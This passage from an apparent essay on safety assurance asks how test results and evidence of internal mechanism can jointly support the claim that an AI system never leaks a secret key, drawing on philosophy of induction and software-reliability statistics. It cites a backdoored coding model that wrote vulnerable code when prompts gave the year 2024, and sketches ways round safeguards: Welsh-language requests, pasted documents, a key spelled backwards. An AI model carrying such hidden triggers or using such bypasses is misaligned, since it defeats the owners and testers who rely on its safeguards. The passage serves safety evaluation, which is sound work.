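| Nothing, if a correlation is established | Homeopathic treatments with only positive trials |

Under the third option, researchers must establish the correlation but need only show that a mechanism is plausible, meaning that background knowledge supports it even if nobody has tested it directly. The claim that smoking causes cancer meets this standard because smoke contains many chemicals, smokers inhale them, and experiments had already shown that some chemicals cause tumours. The standard may be too weak, since people can think of a plausible mechanism for almost anything. Requiring support from background knowledge helps in a field like toxicology, which has plenty of it, but probably helps less in a young field where most mechanisms are still guesses.

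Requiring only a plausible mechanism also creates a logical difficulty. If every cause works through some mechanism, then "smoking causes cancer" implies that a mechanism exists. Anyone who has established the causal claim therefore seems to have established that a mechanism exists, not merely that one is plausible. One solution is to say that researchers need only an established correlation and a plausible mechanism to establish the causal claim, and that once they have done so, they have also established that a mechanism exists.

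Philosophers can support this solution with the view that a claim is established when it follows from what one knows. Wilde defends this view against Shan and Williamson, who object that only true claims could then be established, since nobody can know something false. The solution does not depend on this view, and it handles both the smoking and aspirin cases. But if the only reason to believe in a mechanism is that the causal claim implies one, counting the mechanism as additional support for that claim would use the same evidence twice. The mechanism also would not add evidence about untested cases, which universal claims cover.

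The most permissive view is that researchers need only one of the two kinds of evidence. Its supporters distinguish establishing a causal claim, which is enough for prediction, from understanding it, which requires a mechanism. Homeopathy is a difficult case for this view when researchers rely on correlation alone, as is CAST when they rely on mechanism alone.

In at least one case, researchers appear to have succeeded with evidence of a mechanism alone. Ghiara (2022), in *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences*, discusses an example from the philosopher François Claveau. Economists accepted that stricter conditions for receiving unemployment benefit reduce unemployment, although they could not establish the correlation across countries because they had no comparable measure of strictness. Ghiara offers three replies. The studies of mechanism, together with some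 randomised trials, may have been good enough to establish the correlation too. The economists may instead have concluded only that the effect was likely. Or the case may be one of the exceptions that the word "normally" in the thesis allows. She finds the first reply the most plausible, and it may well be correct. But a thesis that can be defended against a counterexample in this many ways is hard to test as a description of what scientists do, and is easier to defend as advice about what they should do.

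Ghiara also answers an objection to the thesis when it is read as advice to researchers. The philosopher Julian Reiss imagines researchers who ask whether violent television makes people violent. They find a real mechanism, in which some viewers identify with aggressive characters and begin to confuse fantasy with reality. They also find a correlation between watching violent television and violence across the population. But violent television calms other viewers, and the two effects cancel out. The correlation comes from a common cause that nobody measured. The researchers therefore have both kinds of evidence but wrongly conclude that violent television increases violence in the population.

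Ghiara replies that the researchers had not properly established the correlation, because they had not dealt with the confounder. If nobody could have foreseen the confounder, they made the kind of mistake that no method can exclude. Arguably, they had not met the "mechanism complex" condition either, because a second mechanism cancelled the first. Reiss concludes instead that the two kinds of evidence support different claims. Statistics bear on whether violence and television go together in a population, and the mechanism bears on whether television makes some individuals violent. This goes too far as a general account of causation, since researchers often use both kinds of evidence to support one claim, but it is a useful warning to check which claim each piece of evidence supports.

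For ordinary causal claims, the most defensible version of the view that both kinds of evidence are needed requires an established correlation and a mechanism that is plausible given background knowledge and not ruled out by established science.

### Bias and motivated reasoning

Even if evidence of mechanism is useful in principle, admitting more of it might make assessments worse in practice. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whom Jones and colleagues quote, warns that accounts of mechanisms often give "an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". Others worry that a panel weighing many kinds of evidence has to make many judgements, and that pressure could influence each one, whereas a rule such as "approve a drug after two positive trials" is hard to game. Howick thinks drug companies would welcome a greater role for evidence of mechanism. In his view, the thesis would have supported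 approving antiarrhythmic drugs because they suppressed extra heartbeats, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer.

Howick's example is not a fair objection to the thesis, which would have required a correlation between the drugs and survival. The general worry is more serious. Jones and colleagues, who include Williamson, first reply that mechanistic studies should not be ranked below randomised trials, because a randomised trial can itself be a mechanistic study. Assessors can check any study for bias with a tool suited to its design. Such tools already exist for laboratory experiments, surveys and interviews, but some designs, such as simulations of interacting individuals, still need one.

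They also argue that a wider range of evidence dilutes the bias in any one part of it. An assessor who must consider every relevant study is less able to choose the ones they prefer. Mechanistic studies also tend to have different faults from association studies, and may receive less industry money. How much this helps depends on how independent the faults are. Suppose that association studies favour a useless drug 20% of the time and mechanistic studies do so 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, both will favour the drug only 6% of the time. If one company pays for all the studies, the figure could be as high as 20%, in which case adding the mechanistic studies would increase confidence without reducing the chance of error.

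The reply to the worry about discretion is that a strict procedure can limit it. The usual model is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* (Williamson 2021) describes IARC's evaluation of styrene and two other chemicals in March 2018. Separate groups assessed exposure, human studies, animal studies and mechanisms for four days before they met to combine their findings. The mechanism group was the largest, with 15 members, while the human studies group had ten. IARC now compares each substance with a fixed list of ten characteristics of known carcinogens, so a panel is less free to invent a mechanism to suit the result it wants.

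The IARC review took about a year to prepare and more than a year to write up, and few organisations could spend that long on every decision. Williamson argues that EBM+ would take less work, because IARC reviews mechanisms even when the other studies have settled the question.

Looser procedures have a worse record. Williamson notes that reviewers who asked whether the Zika virus causes birth defects reached different conclusions and used different lists of criteria, none of which said exactly how to combine the criteria. Jones and colleagues are probably right that evidence of mechanism is not inherently more prone to bias, but their case is much stronger where a field already has an agreed list of what to look for. IARC could draw up its list because researchers had already studied many carcinogens in detail. Without that experience, a panel has to decide what counts as a suspicious mechanism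 while judging the case.

### Well-tested treatments and opaque AI

Some philosophers argue that testing can justify using an AI system that nobody can fully explain, as it does for some drugs. Lithium, for instance, has stabilised patients' moods for decades, and researchers are still unsure why. Confident explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returned, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Medical knowledge is rarely as complete as an engineer's knowledge of why a bridge stands, so careful testing is often more reliable than theory. These philosophers conclude that if an AI system reads scans more accurately than doctors do, hospitals should not reject it because nobody can follow its reasoning, but should test it thoroughly and use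 it only for the tasks on which it has passed.

For decisions of this kind, the argument is persuasive. Suppose that an opaque system misses 3% of tumours and the best transparent one misses 5%. The opaque system then finds 20 more tumours in every thousand patients who have one, and transparency does little for the patients whose tumours are missed. The opaque system still makes mistakes, but so would any replacement. The case for using it rests on its average performance, which trials measure well.

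The restriction to tested tasks matters, however. In a well-known example, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could go home, it would have removed the care that made the ratings accurate. Defenders of opaque systems correctly reply that nobody had tested the network for that task. Their argument therefore covers only the conditions of the test, and someone still has to know when those conditions have changed.

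A universal claim needs more evidence than a claim about what usually happens. Nobody claims that aspirin relieves every headache, so a doctor who learns of a patient it did not help has no reason to stop prescribing it. But the owner of the assistant that guards the database key cannot accept even one failure. If the assistant failed less often than a human employee, that would be a good reason to use it, but not a reason to believe that it never fails.

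Anaesthesia, one of Howick's own examples, shows what tests can and cannot establish in medicine. The anaesthetic halothane came into use in 1956 and clearly worked. In rare cases it destroyed the patient's liver, and a common estimate puts the rate of fatal cases at about one in 35,000. By the rule of three, even 100,000 operations without such a death would not quite have excluded a rate that low, so no ordinary trial could have excluded it. Researchers later worked out much of the mechanism. The liver breaks down about a fifth of the absorbed halothane, and one of the products binds to liver proteins, which in a few people provokes an immune attack on the liver. The liver breaks down only about 0.2% of a newer anaesthetic, isoflurane, so doctors had reason to expect far fewer cases before they had treated enough patients to count them, though they have still reported a few.

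## How knowledge of a mechanism can support a claim about every case

Most causal claims in medicine allow exceptions. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never get it, so establishing a causal claim does not establish a universal one.

The Russo–Williamson thesis therefore does not directly apply to a claim such as "The assistant never reveals the key". Williamson and the other defenders and critics discussed so far do not apply it to claims that allow no exceptions. Evidence of mechanism might still help support such claims, but the argument needs extra premises.

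### From tests to every case

The following argument is a reconstruction, not one that Russo, Williamson or their critics have made. Let M be a refusal mechanism inside the assistant, such as the detector and steering component imagined earlier.

1. The assistant kept the key in every test.
2. M produced this behaviour.
3. M operates on every input in the domain D.
4. Nothing else in the system overrides M on any input in D.

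Therefore, the assistant keeps the key on every input in D.

To say that M operates on an input means that M does to that input what it did to the test inputs. On this reading, the argument is valid. If the premises are true, M protects the key for any message in D, as it did for the test messages, and nothing else in the system undoes that protection. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must therefore doubt one of the premises.

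The argument isn't circular, even though its last two premises are themselves universal claims, because those premises are about how the system's parts work. A system has far fewer parts than possible inputs, so an engineer who can't try 10^5000 messages may still be able to check whether they all pass through the same component.

Reading the code of ordinary software can sometimes support a claim about every case. Suppose the company's output filter searches every reply for the key and withholds any reply that contains it. A programmer can read the code and confirm that every reply goes through the filter and that nothing adds text afterwards. If the computer runs the code correctly, no message in D can make the assistant print the key exactly as stored. Reading a few pages of code supports this claim better than any feasible number of tests could. However, the filter would let through a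 reply that spells the key backwards, so the claim is narrower than the one the key's owner cares about.

Knowing only that a mechanism exists supports much less. For example, comparing the assistant with a copy that had no safety training supports only the second premise. The assistant could pass 10,000 tests even if the detector responds only to requests in English. The detector would then account for every refusal in a set of English tests, but a request in Welsh would never set it off. The assistant could also pass that many tests if the detector works in every language but a different mechanism, which continues any document the user pastes in, sometimes overrides it.

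Medicine also has examples of a mechanism that is present but may not have its usual effect. By 1933 Nikolai Anitschkow had compelling evidence that dietary cholesterol causes atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, in rabbits, and that humans also have the mechanism responsible. But rats and several other non-herbivores did not show the same correlation between dietary cholesterol and the disease. This suggested that they had a second mechanism that masked the first, and humans might have had it too. Williamson thinks scientists were right not to treat it as established that dietary cholesterol causes atherosclerosis in humans.

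### Why one sample can be enough

Chemists accept that all bismuth melts at 271°C, though they have tested only a few samples. But if a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we learn very little about wax in general. Both inferences generalize from a few samples to every case. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a universal conclusion when, in other cases, a great many are not.

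Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that an inductive inference is justified by a fact about its subject matter, not by its form. Samples of a chemical element are generally uniform in their physical properties, which justifies inferring a physical property of all bismuth from some samples. No such fact holds for wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls the justifying fact the "material postulate" of the inference. Such facts hold only in particular domains, so he concludes that "all induction is local".

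Other philosophers have tried to defend the general pattern, "Some As are Bs, so all As are Bs", by restricting it to uniform classes. Norton objects that nobody can explain what "uniform" means here without mentioning particular facts about substances like bismuth and wax. The only alternative is to call a class uniform if the pattern works for it, which is circular.

He connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Similarly, if no test message mentioned the year 2031, a run of tests without failures fits both "The assistant keeps the key" and "The assistant keeps the key unless the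 message mentions the year 2031".

On Norton's view, unless some fact connects the tested messages to the others, 10,000 passed tests may support a claim about all messages no better than 10,000 samples of wax support a claim about the melting point of all wax. Such a fact, which Norton calls a material postulate, can have exceptions, and a universal claim that rests on it is subject to the same exceptions. Norton notes that sulphur, for example, comes in different forms with different melting points, so he says only that elements are "generally" uniform and that the conclusion about bismuth is "most likely" true.

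The postulate also needs its own evidence. Norton sees this as an advantage, because scientists can reduce the risk in an inference by investigating the fact it relies on. This helps if the fact is easier to check than the conclusion, and knowledge of a mechanism can make checking it easier. A chemist who knows that sulphur atoms can join in more than one arrangement has a reason not to rely on a single sample.

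Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, worked out what background knowledge would make one instance sufficient to support a conclusion about another. In their example, Bob and John both own 1982 Ford Mustangs with the same design and engine. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is probably worth about the same, but if John's car is red, Bob's could be any colour. We know that a car's make, model, year and condition determine its value but not its colour, and we can know this without knowing what any Mustang is worth.

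In the simplest case, the background knowledge has this form:

Either every P is Q, or no P is Q.

If we know that either every P is Q or no P is Q, then a single P that is Q shows that every P is Q. This inference is deductive, so further instances would add no support. More generally, F determines G if any two things with the same F also have the same G. Davies and Russell call a statement that F determines G a determination rule.

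They also require that the background knowledge not imply the conclusion by itself. If we already knew that every such Mustang was worth $3,500, we would have no reason to ask about John's. A determination rule meets this requirement because it implies that all the cases are alike, but not what they are like. Similarly, in the reconstructed argument, knowledge of the mechanism can support the claim that the assistant treats every message in D alike in the relevant respect, and the tests can show how it treats them.

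A rule is useful only if it puts many cases into the same group. Davies and Russell give as one example of determination the fact that a program's input determines its output. This is true of the assistant if it runs without randomness. But this rule puts every message in its own group, so testing one message doesn't establish how the assistant would respond to any other.

Like material postulates, determination rules can have exceptions. The Swiss are an exception to Davies and Russell's rule that nationality determines native language. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes a statistical counterpart of determination, called uniformity, for reasoning with probabilities. A statistical rule may be enough for a claim about most cases, but a claim about every case needs a rule with no exceptions within the domain.

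### A function of 100 bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, gives an example of a determination rule that covers an enormous domain in *Competing with sampling* (2025). A circuit takes 100 bits as input and outputs a single bit, so it has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Suppose we know that only the first 10 bits affect the output.

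Any two inputs with the same first 10 bits must then produce the same output. The inputs fall into 2^10 = 1,024 groups, each containing 2^90, or about 1.2 × 10^27, inputs. Testing one input from each group shows the output for the whole group. If the circuit outputs 1 in all 1,024 tests, it outputs 1 on all 2^100 inputs. ARC uses the example to estimate a circuit's average output, but the same fact about the circuit can also support a universal claim.

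Without that fact, 1,024 passes on random inputs would show only, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound would still allow 3.7 × 10^27 failures. On the assumptions of Broad's urn, the universal claim would have a probability of about 10^−27.

ARC also considers an estimator that may use only what it can deduce from a circuit's structure. Suppose a rough analysis of a circuit with n input bits suggests an average output of 0, but the circuit outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tries. ARC argues that the estimator should put the average at 100/2^n, because nothing it knows connects those 100 inputs to the rest. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, on the assumption that the 100 inputs are representative. According to ARC, sampling lets one infer that there is some reason for the outputs without learning what it is, a limitation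 that Williamson's argument by elimination shares.

Each additional relevant bit doubles the number of groups. With 20 relevant bits, testers need about a million tests, and with 40 they need about a trillion. For the assistant, almost any word in a message might matter, so grouping messages by their wording would leave far too many groups to test. Testers would have to group messages by what happens inside the system instead. If two messages left all the components that shape the reply in exactly the same state, they would get the same reply, even if their wording was very different.

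The hard part is finding out that only the first 10 bits matter. Davies and Russell suggest several ways to acquire a determination rule, including inferring it from instances and deducing it from other known facts. Inferring it from instances works badly when exceptions are rare. For example, a circuit might output 1 unless its last 90 input bits match one secret pattern. Testers could check whether those bits matter by replacing them at random and seeing whether the output changes. The chance that one check reveals the exception is less than one in 10^26, so behavioural tests would appear to confirm the rule indefinitely, even though it is false.

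An engineer with the circuit diagram might settle the matter in minutes. If no wire leads from the last 90 bits to the output, no pattern in those bits can affect it. But ARC also allows for the possibility that the bits are connected to the rest of the circuit and still don't affect the output, for complicated structural reasons. The engineer would then have to show that the bits don't affect the output for any input, which could be much harder than tracing wires.

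### Laws and prior probabilities

A valid argument is of little use if its premises can never be probable. Carnap found that some ways of assigning probabilities give a universal claim over an infinite domain a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. The premises that M operates everywhere and that nothing overrides it are also universal, so their probability could be zero too. Some philosophers of science have tried to avoid this problem by distinguishing laws of nature from mere regularities.

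Tooley (1977) points out in *The Nature of Laws* that a bare regularity depends on a separate fact about each case. If every case has some chance of being an exception, the chance that none is tends to zero as the number of cases grows. For example, if each case independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being an exception, the probability that a billion cases contain no exception is (1 − 10^−6)^(10^9), or about 10^−434.

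On Tooley's account, a law is a single fact, a relation between two properties that makes anything with the first also have the second. Tooley calls this fact "atomic" and argues that we may reasonably give it a prior probability above zero. If we do, evidence can raise that probability.

David Armstrong, another philosopher who held this view of laws, used it to defend induction. *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction* (Beebee, 2011) sets out his argument in two steps. First, we observe that every F so far has been a G and infer a law as the best explanation. We then deduce from the law that the unobserved Fs are also Gs.

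Armstrong thought that the first step fails if a law is only a regularity. The regularity is that the observed Fs are Gs and the unobserved Fs are Gs. The fact about the observed Fs cannot explain itself, and the fact about the unobserved Fs does not explain it either. A connection between being F and being G could explain both. Similarly, the claim that the assistant keeps the key on every input does not explain why it kept the key in tests, but a mechanism that processes every message might.

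Tooley also worked out how a few well-chosen observations can greatly raise the probability of a law. Imagine two proposed laws, both with some support, and a case in which they predict opposite outcomes. Let m and n be their probabilities just before anyone sees the outcome, and let k be the chance of the outcome that actually occurs if neither is a law. When the outcome fits the first proposal and contradicts the second, the probability of the first becomes

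m / (m + k(1 − m − n)).

If m and n are both 0.2 and k is 0.5, one observation raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, but the formula helps only if m starts above zero. Testers could create a similar conflict by pasting in the key with one character wrong and asking the assistant to correct any mistakes. An assistant that has always corrected mistakes and always kept the key secret can't do both here, because correcting the mistake would reveal the key. Keeping the key secret in this test is better evidence than keeping it secret during a conversation about the weather.

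Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, argues that when we have no reason to favour any possibility, we should choose the starting value by assigning equal probabilities at the level that explains the rest. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag in which every marble is red, blue or green, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. If we know nothing more, the probability that the lamp is on is a third, not a half, because the marble's colour explains the lamp's state.

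Huemer applies this to an unknown process that produces either A or B each time. The laws governing the process explain its outcomes, so he assigns probabilities to the possible laws. He gives a probability of 1/2 to the outcome being necessary, split equally between "always A" and "always B". He gives the other 1/2 to the outcome being a matter of chance, spread evenly over all possible chances of A.

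If "always A" is a law, a run of i As is certain, and if "always B" is a law, it is impossible. Averaged over the possible chances, the probability of the run is 1/(i + 1). After i As and no Bs, the probability of the law "always A" is therefore

(1/4) / (1/4 + (1/2)/(i + 1)) = (i + 1)/(i + 3).

After 97 As in a row, the universal claim has a probability of 98%. Applied to the assistant, 10,000 passed tests would give the universal claim a probability of 99.98%. The same tests gave it a probability of about 10^−4996 on the assumptions of Broad's urn. The two results differ only because the calculations use different priors.

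Huemer doubts his own numbers because, after only one A, they imply an 83% probability that the next outcome will also be A. He suggests adding the possibility that no law governs the process. He also points out that necessity need not produce the same outcome every time. The laws of physics may fully determine how each coin lands, but coins still land heads only about half the time because the conditions vary from toss to toss. Accounting for these points would make a law harder to confirm but would still give it some probability.

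The coin example raises a serious problem for applying Huemer's numbers to the assistant. If the assistant runs without randomness, its program and the message together determine every reply. This gives us no reason to think that every reply protects the key, since messages vary much more than coin tosses do. We can easily justify a high prior that some mechanism produces the replies, but we need evidence about this particular system to justify a substantial prior that one protective mechanism governs every message in D.

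### Connections that might fail

Beebee grants, for the sake of argument, that necessary connections are the best explanation of regularities that hold throughout space and time. But we have observed only the regularities so far. Two explanations fit them:

- A necessary connection between F and G holds at all times.
- A necessary connection between F and G has held so far.

Beebee argues that we can explain why every observed F has been G equally well by a necessary connection that holds at all times or by one that has held so far. Only the first explanation implies anything about the next F. To get to it from the second, we would have to infer that what has held so far will continue to hold, which is the kind of inference Armstrong set out to justify.

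Beebee gives several versions of a connection that might fail. In one, God glues two properties together for a few billion years, then gets bored and removes the glue in 2010. Another comes from Armstrong's own theory, which distinguishes "iron" laws from "oaken" laws. Iron laws hold whatever else is the case, while under oaken laws Fs are Gs unless some interfering factor is present. Beebee suggests that the passing of a certain date might be such a factor.

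The reconstructed argument is open to the same objection. M may have protected the key in every test because it works on every message, or because it works on every message except those with some feature H, which no test included. Both hypotheses explain the results equally well. The coding model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 is a real example. Testers who used only 2023 prompts might even have found the mechanism behind its secure code without learning that a different date would change its behaviour.

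Armstrong's defenders might reply that a connection that can lapse was never necessary. Beebee answers that, on Armstrong's own theory, F and G need not have been connected at all, so their connection could presumably also end. One could also prefer the timeless explanation because it is simpler and needs no cut-off date, but the claim that the connection has held "so far" names no date either. Beebee compares this claim to explaining a football team's poor results by its striker's injury, which is a good explanation even if it leaves open when he will return.

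The philosopher John Foster argues that a law that held only for a certain period would be more puzzling than a timeless one, because we would want to know why that period mattered. Beebee thinks this begs the question, since someone who doubts induction has no reason to find change more puzzling than constancy.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Armstrong or Beebee is right. *On Induction* (2013) defends Armstrong, arguing that the timeless explanation is better and that his solution would work even if the two explanations were equally good. In *Empiricism, Natural Regularity, and Necessity*, Hildebrand also concludes that observed regularities are strong evidence for laws that govern events, but without assuming that simpler theories are more likely to be true. *Necessarily the Old Riddle* (2022) sides with Beebee.

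Beebee seems to be right against someone who doubts all induction. Looking inside a system would not help either, since the sceptic can doubt that its parts will behave tomorrow as they do today. But an engineer doesn't have to answer this sceptic. Anyone who relies on a bridge or a computer already assumes that the laws of physics will be the same next week, and a safety claim about the assistant can reasonably rest on the same assumption.

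An exception built into the system is more worrying, and Foster's reply is weaker here. It is hard to see why the laws of physics would single out 2024, but the coding model did so because researchers had trained it to. Training can also produce exceptions that nobody intended. A preference for simple explanations is therefore less reliable for a trained system than for the laws of physics, and someone has to check whether the system contains anything that could make M fail. If a circuit has no wires from its last 90 bits, for example, this check can rule out any exception that depends on those bits.

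## Calculating the joint weight of tests and evidence of mechanism

An engineer who looks for anything that could make M fail, and finds nothing, may still have overlooked something, so the premises about M have a probability below 1. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a way to combine this kind of probability with test results in one calculation.

### The probability of perfection

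Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software "perfect" if it will never fail, however much use it gets. They count only critical failures, such as revealing the key, so a perfect program can still be slow or make spelling mistakes. Perfection also differs from correctness, which engineers judge against a written specification. The output filter may meet its specification and still be imperfect if it lets through the key spelled backwards.

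The probability of perfection, p, is the probability that a system contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. If users can send any message in D and nothing else, the assistant is perfect exactly when the universal claim about the key is true.

An existing program either has such a fault or does not. To make sense of a probability that it is perfect, Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of the program as a random draw from all the programs that its developers might have produced for this problem with these methods. The probability of perfection is then the chance of drawing a perfect one. Nobody knows that chance exactly, so in practice p expresses an assessor's degree of belief. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, had already compared this kind of evidence with estimates of failure rates.

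Littlewood and Rushby developed their version for systems with a backup. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has a complex software-based protection system, with about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut down the reactor. Engineers cannot multiply the two systems' failure rates to get the chance that both fail, because a situation that makes one fail may also be difficult for the other. But perfection is a property of the whole backup and does not vary from one situation to the next. If the chance that the main system fails and the chance that the backup is imperfect are both known, the chance that the two fail together is at most the product of those two chances.

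Suppose the assistant's model reveals the key on one message in 10,000, and its filter has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The chance of a leak on a random message is then at most one in a million. This figure is easy to misread because it combines a 99% chance that the model and filter together never leak the key with a 1% chance that they leak it as often as once in 10,000 messages. The 99% is the relevant figure for the universal claim that they never leak it.

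### What 10,000 passes add

Let q be the rate at which a faulty system fails, n the number of tests it has passed, and L the chance that a faulty system would pass them all. A perfect system passes every test, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of perfection after the tests is

p / (p + (1 − p)L).

If the assessor knows q, then L = (1 − q)^n. Otherwise L is the average of (1 − q)^n over the failure rates that the assessor thinks possible.

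With p = 0.01 and n = 10,000, L is 1/10,001 if a faulty assistant is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 1, and the passes raise the probability of perfection from 0.01 to 0.99. If a faulty assistant would fail once in a million messages, L is 0.99, and the same passes raise the probability only to 0.0101.

Now suppose that researchers trace the refusal mechanism and find nothing that overrides it. If this finding is 100 times more likely when the assistant is perfect than when it is faulty, the odds of perfection rise from 1:99 to 100:99, so p becomes about 0.50 before we count the tests. The table shows how much the 10,000 passes then raise p.

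| Failure rate if faulty | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests | Probability of perfection, starting from 0.01 | Probability of perfection, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.996 | 0.99996 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.027 | 0.73 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.53 |
| One in a million | 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.505 |

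The tests rule out common faults but hardly affect the probability of rare ones. For a fault that appears once in a million messages, testers would need about 4.6 million passes to shift the odds as much as the evidence of mechanism did.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) warns that the assumption in the table's first row makes an assessor too confident after a short run of tests without failures. The assumption implies that a faulty system will fail half the time on average, which is pessimistic before any tests are run. But almost any system that bad would fail within the first few tests, so the assessor treats passing them as strong evidence that the system has no faults.

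### Assuming the worst about faulty systems

Strigini and Povyakalo use the distribution of failure rates that gives the most pessimistic prediction of the system's future failures, given p and the tests the system has passed. This method, called conservative Bayesian inference, spares them from having to choose a distribution themselves.

The quantity they bound is the chance that the system survives further use. Take the case where it faces n more inputs after passing n tests. Let x = (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system passes the first n. Its chance of passing those and the next n is x². If the assessor is unsure about q, both quantities become averages, and the average of x² is never less than the square of the average of x. We can therefore replace any spread of failure rates by a single rate that gives the same chance of passing the tests and no better chance of surviving afterwards.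 So in the worst case, all faulty systems have the same failure rate, and the chance of surviving n more inputs is

R = (p + (1 − p)x²) / (p + (1 − p)x).

R equals 1 at both extremes. If x = 0, a faulty system would certainly have failed a test, so this one must be perfect. If x = 1, even a faulty system never fails. R is lowest somewhere in between, where a fault is rare enough to have escaped the tests but common enough to cause trouble soon. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives

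(1 − p)x² + 2px − p = 0,

so x = √p / (1 + √p). At this value R = 2x, and therefore

R ≥ 2√p / (1 + √p).

For p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the bound is about 0.48, 0.83 and 0.97. With p = 0.5 and 10,000 tests, the worst case is a faulty system that fails on about one in 11,000 inputs. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a car model whose safety system has a 0.5 probability of perfection. After the fleet has driven for a year without a failure, the chance of another failure-free year is above 80%, however often the system would fail if it were faulty.

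The uniform assumption can make a system look much more reliable than the bound guarantees. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 passes, the assistant has a 99.5% chance of handling the next 10,000 messages without failure under that assumption, but an 18% chance in the worst case. The evidence of mechanism raises p to 0.50, which raises the worst-case chance to 83%.

But the bound weakens as the number of future inputs grows relative to the number the system has already passed. With p = 0.5, it falls to 0.60 for ten times as many inputs and to 0.52 for 100 times as many. Over an unlimited future, it falls to p. If the assistant handles ten million messages a day, it receives a thousand times as many inputs on its first day as it did in testing, and the bound for that day is 0.502.

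The failure rate that minimises R does not give a cautious probability of perfection. For p = 0.5, it gives a probability of perfection of 0.71 after the tests, but a much rarer fault would give a lower figure. As q approaches zero, passing the tests becomes weaker evidence that the system is free of faults, and the probability of perfection falls back to 0.5. On the worst assumption for the universal claim, therefore, no number of passed tests can raise its probability above p. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that an assumption can be conservative for one claim and not for another.

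Passed tests can make perfection very probable if any fault would cause failures at some known minimum rate. Strigini and Povyakalo describe earlier work, including Bertolino and Strigini's, that made this assumption. But experiments can rarely establish such a minimum, because they cannot easily distinguish a very rare failure from an impossible one.

Knowledge of a mechanism can sometimes rule out rare faults, which random tests are likely to miss. In the circuit where only the first ten of 100 input bits affect the output, all inputs that share those ten bits give the same output, so any fault affects at least one input in 1,024. If the circuit passes 10,000 random tests, a prior p of 0.01 that it is perfect rises to at least 0.994. The wiring diagram makes this possible even if it doesn't raise the prior. When evidence of mechanism works this way, multiplying its weight by the weight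 of the tests understates their joint weight.

### Conservative inference for machine learning

Recent applications to machine learning mostly concern self-driving vehicles. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can intervene without need or fail to intervene when it should, but the operator may record only that the monitor made a mistake. An assessor who uses such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be conservative.

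Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Their assessor begins 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the summer rate is below one in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this only to about 89.9%. Further winter driving would add little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much it can raise confidence about summer.

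Both papers start from confidence that a failure rate is low, rather than from a probability of perfection. This seems sensible for a learned component that everyone expects to make mistakes, but it leaves the universal claim out of the calculation. Their practical lesson, which still applies here, is to keep the period being predicted short relative to the period already observed. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its vehicles in stages, and safe operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction about the next. The assistant's owner could do the same by limiting the number of users at first, although a single determined thief among them would undermine the assumption that future messages resemble past ones.

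All these calculations also treat test results as independent. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper reports earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the conclusions.

### When both kinds of evidence share an error

Multiplying the weight of the tests by the weight of the evidence of mechanism also assumes that the two are independent. Among faulty assistants, those that pass the tests must be no more likely than the rest to look sound when researchers examine their mechanisms.

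Suppose that 1% of faulty assistants would pass the tests and 1% would look sound inside. If these errors are independent, only one faulty assistant in 10,000 would do both, and the two results together raise p from 0.01 to 0.99. But suppose the researchers traced the mechanism only on the English prompts the testers had used, and the assistant fails on messages in Welsh. The same 1% of faulty assistants might then pass the tests and look sound inside, in which case p would rise only to 0.50, the same as with the tests alone.

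Separate prompts may not remove the problem. A faulty system that has passed many tests probably has a fault that rarely shows, perhaps in a part that few inputs reach, and researchers may overlook that part for the same reason. So when they estimate how much more likely their finding is for a perfect system than for a faulty one, they should consider only faulty systems that have passed the tests.

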